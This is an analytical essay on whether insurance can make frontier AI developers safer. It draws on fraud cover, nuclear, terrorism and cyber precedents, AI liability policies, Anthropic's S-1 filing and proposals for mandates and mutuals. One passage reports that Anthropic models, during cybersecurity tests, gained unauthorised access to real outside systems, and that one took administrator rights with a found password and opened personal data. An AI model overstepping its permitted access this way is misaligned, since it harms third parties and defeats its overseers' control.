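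A company that wires money to someone impersonating its chief executive loses its own money, so it already has a good reason to prevent the fraud, and the distortion is small. Trout treats insurance for a firm's own losses as a side issue for the same reason.

The invented company from the earlier premium example expects to lose $1,800 a year to impostors. Suppose a callback routine would halve that loss and cost $700 a year in staff time. Without insurance, the routine saves the company $900 a year, so the company adopts it. With a $250,000 sublimit, the company bears only $1,250 of the expected loss. The routine then saves it $625, which is less than the routine costs, so the company doesn't adopt it. If the insurer offers a $275 discount, equal to what the routine saves the insurer, the company adopts it again. The discount leads the company to take the same precaution it would have taken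 without insurance, as Abraham and Schwarcz would predict.

The company would keep a cheaper routine, at $500, with or without insurance. Callbacks cost little and sublimits leave the company with most of its expected loss, so moral hazard in this kind of insurance is probably modest.

An insurer could still do better than the baseline if managers underestimate the danger. If they think the yearly chance of a fraud is 0.1% when it is really 0.5%, they will value the $500 callback routine at only $180 a year and skip it. An insurer that requires callbacks would correct their mistake. Small companies that have never encountered a cloned voice may well underestimate the risk this way, but their policies are far too small for an insurer to check much. A $250,000 sublimit is one four-hundredth of the level at which, by Trout's account, insurers start to look closely.

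Criminals react to both precautions and insurance. If one company adopts callbacks, thieves may move on to another, so a fall in insured claims can overstate the fall in fraud. Insurance can also attract crime by making victims more willing to pay, as people fear with kidnap and ransomware cover. *Third Party Moral Hazard* (2019) argues that deductibles and required precautions are poor remedies for this. Payment fraud seems less exposed to the problem, because the insurer pays only after the thief has the money, and the employee who sends it doesn't know it is going to a thief.

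The theory therefore predicts that buying fraud cover won't make companies much more careful if they already understand the risk. Researchers could test this by running the staged-request trial described earlier on companies before and after they buy cover, and on similar companies that don't buy it. If large, well-informed companies with plenty to lose made far more callbacks after buying cover, the theory would be wrong about this case. A rise only among small companies that had underestimated the risk would fit the theory.

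Insurance can be worth buying even if it doesn't reduce fraud. A company that would struggle to survive a $190,000 loss may sensibly pay a premium to avoid the risk.

### Applying the test to a frontier AI developer

A company that builds the most capable AI models could harm people who never dealt with it, and the damage could exceed the value of everything it owns. An essay in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so beyond that point the company would have no financial reason to prevent further harm.

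The distortion looks large here, but Trout finds that AI companies being judgment-proof isn't the main reason. Trout asks whether they could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Based on 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay. Several startups probably couldn't, and OpenAI's position was unclear.

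In this example, insurance does little for the largest companies. A $20 billion policy would multiply the amount at stake by 21 for a startup with $1 billion in assets, but would raise it by only a tenth for a company with $200 billion. If the harm were $1 trillion, the large company would be judgment-proof too, but no insurer could cover much of the gap.

Trout thinks other distortions matter more for these companies, above all the race for market share. A startup spending its investors' money quickly is more likely to fail by falling behind than by causing a disaster. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if each had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, but it seems reasonable.

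Safety research raises a separate problem because a company's rivals benefit from it too. A post from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author is otherwise optimistic about using liability to govern AI, says that liability alone can't solve this. An insurer that only passes the cost of liability on through its premiums can't solve it either. It would have to fund the research or require its customers to fund it.

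A large distortion gives insurers room to reduce harm, but only if they can observe what the developer does. If an insurer can't tell a thorough safety test from a superficial one, it will charge roughly the same premium however careful developers are, and compulsory cover could then make them less careful. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from, and the technology changes quickly.

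Weak liability could also undo this effect. Shavell points out that a firm likely to escape liability takes too little care, and the same problem arises with insurance because the premium reflects only the claims that succeed. In the example, if victims could prove their case only half the time, the precaution would cut the premium by $5 million, exactly what it costs. If they could prove it less often, the firm would skip the precaution even if the insurer could observe its care perfectly. Victims of an AI system may well find it hard to prove what caused their loss.

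Catastrophes are too rare to test the theory by counting them, but researchers could look at precautions. If being judgment-proof makes developers careless, poorer companies should spend less than richer ones on preventing harm to outsiders, after accounting for the size and capability of their models. Finding no such difference would be evidence against that part of the explanation. The broader claim would fail if insurers could observe precautions and charged careless developers much more, yet developers tested and secured their models just as before or changed only their paperwork. If insurers never managed to charge careful and careless developers different prices, the theory could still be right, but it would not support insuring AI as a way to make it safer.

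## Cover for frontier AI risks

An insurer can influence a frontier developer only if it is willing to sell that developer a policy. Insurers now sell cover for AI failures, but mostly in amounts that suit a business with a customer service chatbot.

### AI liability policies on sale

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout, sells liability cover for AI agents (software that carries out tasks for its user). Its policy for ElevenLabs covers financial losses from data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that AI presents as fact), according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Established insurers back the policy.

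The losses on that list come from errors by ElevenLabs' own agents. Neither item would describe the loss if a thief used the company's software to take $190,000 from another company. ElevenLabs is best known for software that can copy human voices, so its insurer could in principle demand safeguards against thieves who clone them.

An AI agent has to pass an audit before AIUC will cover it. The audit follows a standard of about 50 requirements, which AIUC modelled on Moody's credit ratings and on SOC 2, a common audit of how software firms protect customers' data. AgentInsured, a website about insurance for AI agents, says the audit includes more than 5,000 simulated attacks and a review of the company's incident response plans. Insurance Journal reported that both the price and availability of cover depend on the results. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurers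 can often make customers take particular steps to get certified.

Testing on this scale helps measure common failures. If an agent passed 5,000 independent tests that resembled real use, a statistician could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 0.06%. An agent that handles a million conversations a month could still fail up to about 600 times a month, a frequency that an insurer can price. The same tests would provide almost no information about a disaster that might happen once in a billion conversations.

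Armilla AI (2026), another start-up, raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January. Armilla is a coverholder, a firm that insurers at Lloyd's authorise to issue policies for them. It describes its cover as "all risks", which in insurance normally means every cause of loss that the policy doesn't exclude, so a buyer would need to read the exclusions to know what is covered.

Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI makers' performance guarantees for their models. The policy pays when a model's measured performance falls below an agreed level, so nobody has to win a lawsuit first, but Munich Re has to examine the model before setting a price. Testudo sells cover for what ISO's generative AI exclusions remove. Some older insurers are adding AI to policies they already sell. CFC, for example, is doing so in its professional liability and cyber policies, according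 to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

Armilla's $25 million would have covered one sixtieth of the $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### What the developers carry themselves

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed the public registration statement for its stock market listing, known as an S-1, in which American companies must describe the main risks to investors. Anthropic warns in it that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The company also states that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*,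 2026).

The filing also describes more ordinary gaps. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not pay all of the copyright settlement, that the company's directors and officers cover is getting more expensive, and that the company has given uncapped indemnities. These are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit, so a policy with a limit can't fully back them.

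Companies selling shares have a strong reason to list every risk, because investors can sue over a risk the company left out. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a disaster is. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls the filing's risk factors the wildest ever in such a filing, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company downplays the danger.

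An underwriter would learn more from the incidents in the filing. Mills reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Insurers can count such incidents even if none leads to a claim.

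Anthropic has advertised for a head of insurance to build the function "from the ground up", which suggests it had little in-house expertise before. Mowshowitz puts the company's current funds at $131 billion, so its copyright settlement came to little more than 1% of that.

OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, arranged by the broker Aon, according to a Financial Times report cited by Insurance Journal. Another source said the amount was much lower, and all the sources agreed that it fell far short of what OpenAI might owe in lawsuits. OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors by then, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), so even $300 million of cover equaled only 0.5% of that.

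OpenAI and Anthropic both considered using investors' money to settle claims. OpenAI also considered a captive, an insurance company that a business sets up mainly to insure itself (Stocktwits' *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*). A captive can be a sensible way to set money aside, but it belongs to the company it insures, so it has little reason to challenge that company's safety decisions.

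Trout reports that brokers think AI developers' ordinary liability policies probably cover most of the AI harms seen so far, such as hallucinations. For catastrophes, though, Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The policies also cap the payout for a single underlying error, however many people sue over it.

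### Why fraud cover is a poor model

The hypothetical crime insurer with 10,000 policies expects about 50 frauds a year. If AI doubled that rate, the insurer would see it within a year and could raise its prices at the next renewal. No claim could cost it more than $250,000.

An insurer of frontier developers would learn far more slowly. Suppose it covers four developers, each with an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of ten years with no catastrophe is 0.99 to the 40th power, or about 67%. If each developer's risk were 0.1% a year, the chance would be about 96%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising in either case, though the insurer should charge ten times as much if the risk is 1%.

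Assuming that losses are independent is also optimistic. Thousands of businesses may run the same AI model, and rival developers use similar methods, so one flaw could cause losses at many businesses at once, whereas thieves have to deceive companies one at a time. Kalinich at Aon was worried about this kind of upstream failure.

When a fraud policy has a low limit, the insured company bears most of its own loss, so it has a reason to call back to verify payment requests. In an AI catastrophe, third parties bear the loss beyond the limit once the developer has run out of money. They also have to prove that the developer owes them damages, whereas a fraud victim only has to show its own insurer that an impostor took its money.

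Fraud insurers also know which precaution to ask for, a phone call to a number on file. Nobody has yet found a safeguard for frontier AI that is as cheap, simple and easy to check.

### Nuclear power

American utilities largely refused to enter nuclear power in its early years because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plants to carry insurance, capped their liability, and made the government responsible for losses between the insured amount and the cap. In return, insurers pooled their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers (ANI).

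The first arrangement combined $60 million of private insurance with $500 million from the government. Congress later replaced the government's share with payments from the industry. Each site now carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute. The two layers total about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to help the victims.

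ANI does more to check its customers than any fraud insurer. Trout describes how ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge based on the findings. The surcharges agree fairly well with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index from the industry's safety body. This is good evidence that ANI can recognise a badly run plant, but it doesn't show that the surcharge made any plant safer or that ANI knew something the regulator had missed.

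Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from ANI's premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report from 1975 had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. The comparison may slightly overstate the insurers' foresight, because the 1981 study appeared two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, and because premiums include a charge for uncertainty, which would make insurers look more pessimistic than they were.

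After inflation, ANI's maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957, so insurers have taken on only a limited share of the risk. The second layer may matter more for safety, because an accident at one plant costs every other operator money, which gives them all a reason to watch the worst-run plants.

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent for insuring frontier AI. But nuclear insurers had help that AI insurers lack, most importantly a federal regulator that licensed every plant, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurance.

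### Terrorism, pandemics and cyberwar

Before September 2001, American commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge because, as with silent AI cover today, insurers hadn't thought much about it. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers $32.5 billion, out of total damage of about $80 billion. Insurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised prices, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

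Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to sharing large losses. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, an insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines concerned. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until the programme's total reaches $100 billion in a year. It charges insurers nothing in advance, although it can recover some of the money later through surcharges on policyholders. The backstop has kept terrorism cover on sale, but because it is free, it doesn't reward anyone for making buildings safer.

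Insurers can ask a stadium to install barriers, but they have no influence over the people who might attack it. A frontier developer has more control over attackers than a stadium owner does, because people who misuse its AI are using its product.

The effect of the COVID-19 pandemic varied widely between types of insurer. Life insurers had built epidemics into their models and coped fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income hadn't expected long lockdowns, and Trout says many wrongly believed their policies excluded pandemics. That claim fits Britain, where the Supreme Court ruled largely for policyholders in 2021, better than the United States, where many property policies had excluded viruses since 2006 and insurers won most of the cases. Cyber insurers, with no obvious connection to disease, saw claims surge as criminals exploited the move to remote work.

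Restaurants could not have prevented lockdowns, so insurers had no precautions to require and could only exclude the risk or charge for it. An AI disaster could likewise lead to claims on policies that never mention AI, from customers with no influence over the AI's developer.

Cyber insurers face the same problem with war. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia, caused about $3 billion of insured losses. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts, but courts in New Jersey held that the exclusion's wording did not apply to a cyberattack on a civilian company. The parties settled in January 2024.

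Since the end of March 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. An insurer that excludes such attacks has no financial reason to help prevent them. If a foreign government stole an AI model and used it to shut down a power grid, the victims' insurers would probably cite both the war and infrastructure exclusions.

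Trout concludes that insurers price a risk fairly well once they have recognised it, even with very little data, but fail badly when they haven't thought of it. Before 2000, for example, insurers excluded losses from computers that would misread the date, and pressed their customers to fix the computers. An AI catastrophe is now a recognised risk, at least in general terms. But terrorism has been a recognised risk since 2001, and insurers that cover it still rely on the government.

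### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout doesn't expect the market to produce large policies for AI catastrophes by itself, and proposes a law that would require them. The law's details matter a great deal, since Trout expects a different mandate to achieve little.

| | Mandate that Trout expects to achieve little | Mandate that Trout proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many AI developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few developers at the frontier |
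| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Specific catastrophes |
| Smallest limit allowed | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude catastrophes | Insurers can't exclude infrastructure failure or mass-casualty weapons |
| Cover from the developer's own captive | Allowed | Barred |

Under the first mandate, the largest companies would insure themselves through captives, and insurers would sell everyone else small policies and wait for claims data. Under the second, an insurer's first claim might be for $2 billion, so Trout expects insurers to study the risk in advance.

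From conversations in the industry, Trout expects only a few large insurers to sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Ordinary cyber cover costs about 0.05% to 0.5%. Insurers would probably refuse to sell limits much above $500 million, and a developer that couldn't buy the required cover would have to stop work.

Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, which would return its surplus to them and could borrow engineers from their labs. Developers would also face the threat of a joint underwriting association, through which regulators would force insurance companies to share the risk. Trout expects the association to cost developers more and produce less safety work.

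The nuclear industry also has a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which Trout cites as a model. But it covers operators' own losses, such as damage to their plants, while ANI handles claims from the public. So it is a precedent for competitors insuring one another, but not for a mutual that compensates the public after a catastrophe.

An AI mutual would also have very few members. Suppose four developers each pay $200 million a year, which is 10% of a $2 billion limit. If one of them caused a $2 billion loss in the first year, the mutual would be $1.2 billion short. If a shared flaw led to full claims on all four policies, the mutual would owe $8 billion, or ten years of premiums. The members would have to make up the difference unless reinsurers or the government agreed to.

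That would give each developer a strong reason to inspect the others, which is one of the advantages Trout sees in mutuals. But developers would also have to show rivals, or staff shared with rivals, the weaknesses of their unreleased models. The nuclear industry does something similar, but its operators mostly don't compete to develop better reactors.

The leading developers could afford the premiums, as Trout says. On Mowshowitz's figures, $200 million is about 0.15% of Anthropic's funds. But a $2 billion policy adds very little to what a company with that much money already stands to lose, so any improvement in safety would have to come from the mutual's inspections, conditions and research.

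Liability law would affect how hard the mutual tried to make developers safer. Under a negligence rule, courts largely judge a company's care by what its industry normally does. Trout points out that an insurer covering the whole industry would save money by keeping normal practice undemanding. It would push the weakest developer up to the common standard but have much less interest in raising that standard. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless.

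### Liability for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability and for punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked an uninsurable one. The punitive damages would make the developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe beforehand, because nobody could collect from it afterward.

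Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer releases a system with a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The second risk has an expected cost of $100 million, but the developer would be bankrupt long before it had paid, so it mostly ignores it. To make the developer take the full $100 million into account through an accident that has only a 1% chance of happening, a court would have to add punitive damages of

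$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion.

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for more dangerous systems, so an outside insurer would have to accept the risk before release. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests suggest what a near miss might look like, though a victim would still have to prove real damage to win a claim.

The proposal faces legal obstacles in the United States. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the actual damages would be constitutional, and the proposed award is 100 times. The Court has sometimes considered harm that could have happened, so an exception is possible. Also, several states, including California and New York, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, which would undermine the insurance half of the proposal.

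The method still depends on the 0.01% estimate. A court would have more evidence than an insurer because it would be studying an actual accident, but experts could easily disagree about the estimate by a factor of ten, which would change the award by the same factor.

### The government as insurer of last resort

Governments already act as an informal backstop because they deal with the aftermath of disasters. If developers expect a rescue and pay nothing for it, they have less reason to be careful. Proposals for a formal backstop would charge developers in advance.

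In the example above, the government would charge the developer $100 million for a 0.01% chance of $1 trillion in harm. The fee works like a tax on risk, so a developer that halved the chance of disaster would pay half as much. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, proposes setting such fees by surveying experts, with rewards designed to encourage honest answers. The newer paper suggests that prediction markets might help, though Trout says the idea needs considerable work.

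A flat fee would do much less to encourage care. The US fund for oil spill damage gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. Trout regards such funds as the worst arrangement for moral hazard and would accept one only alongside strict regulation.

Governments can tax, and can borrow more than insurers can, so a government backstop could compensate far more victims. But compensation would mean little in the very worst outcomes. If most taxpayers were among those harmed, the backstop could help only through the fee's effect on the developer's behavior beforehand.

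### Objections and replies

Schwarcz and Wolff object that insurers have struggled for decades to price individual companies' cybersecurity and will do worse with a technology that changes faster. Trout accepts that insurers couldn't yet charge careful and careless developers different prices, but replies that even crude premiums, based on how widely a company deploys its models, would make it pay something for growth it now treats as free. Insurers could also refuse cover to developers that lack specific protections, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor login.

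That answer does more to limit activity than to encourage care, because a developer that pays according to its size has a reason to deploy less but not to test more thoroughly. Trout adds, correctly, that a government agency would face the same ignorance, but an agency can require a test or delay a release without first pricing the risk.

Another worry is that insurers would lobby to limit their customers' liability. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby too, that courts tend to award more against insured defendants, and that a study of the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found little sign of insurers' influence. These points apply better to a market with many insurers than to the developer-owned mutual Trout proposes, which would share the developers' political interests and, by Trout's own argument, could profit from low standards under negligence law.

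Private rules might also displace public ones if legislators decide that insurers are already managing the risk. Trout replies that the two can support each other. Car insurers, for instance, promoted airbags and then lobbied for a law requiring them. The nuclear precedent also supports this view, but in that case a public regulator already existed. If American insurers took on frontier AI before the government had developed its own expertise, officials would have little ability to notice if the insurers were managing the risk badly.

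### Whether outside audits could help underwriters

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed in 2026 to hire outside auditors under a White House accord, Reuters reported in December. An underwriter could use an audit to learn whether a developer follows its safety rules. By contrast, insurers can rarely check before a claim whether a policyholder follows its callback rules. If all auditors used the same standard, insurers could compare developers, as lenders compare companies using audited accounts. Auditors could also count near misses, which would accumulate much faster than catastrophes.

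Audits would help insurers much less in estimating the size and likelihood of a disaster. An auditor can confirm that a developer tested a model for dangerous behaviour, but not that a model that passed is safe, and insurers have no past catastrophes from which to learn which controls matter. An insurer could still make the controls a condition of cover, as it does with callbacks, based on reasoning alone.

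The insurer would also have to see the report. Developers may resist, because a frank account of their weaknesses could reach rivals or, as with reports on data breaches, the lawyers of people suing them. A mutual could make full reports a condition of membership and keep them confidential. An ordinary insurer could refuse to quote without a full report, but a developer with $131 billion and no legal duty to insure could go uninsured.
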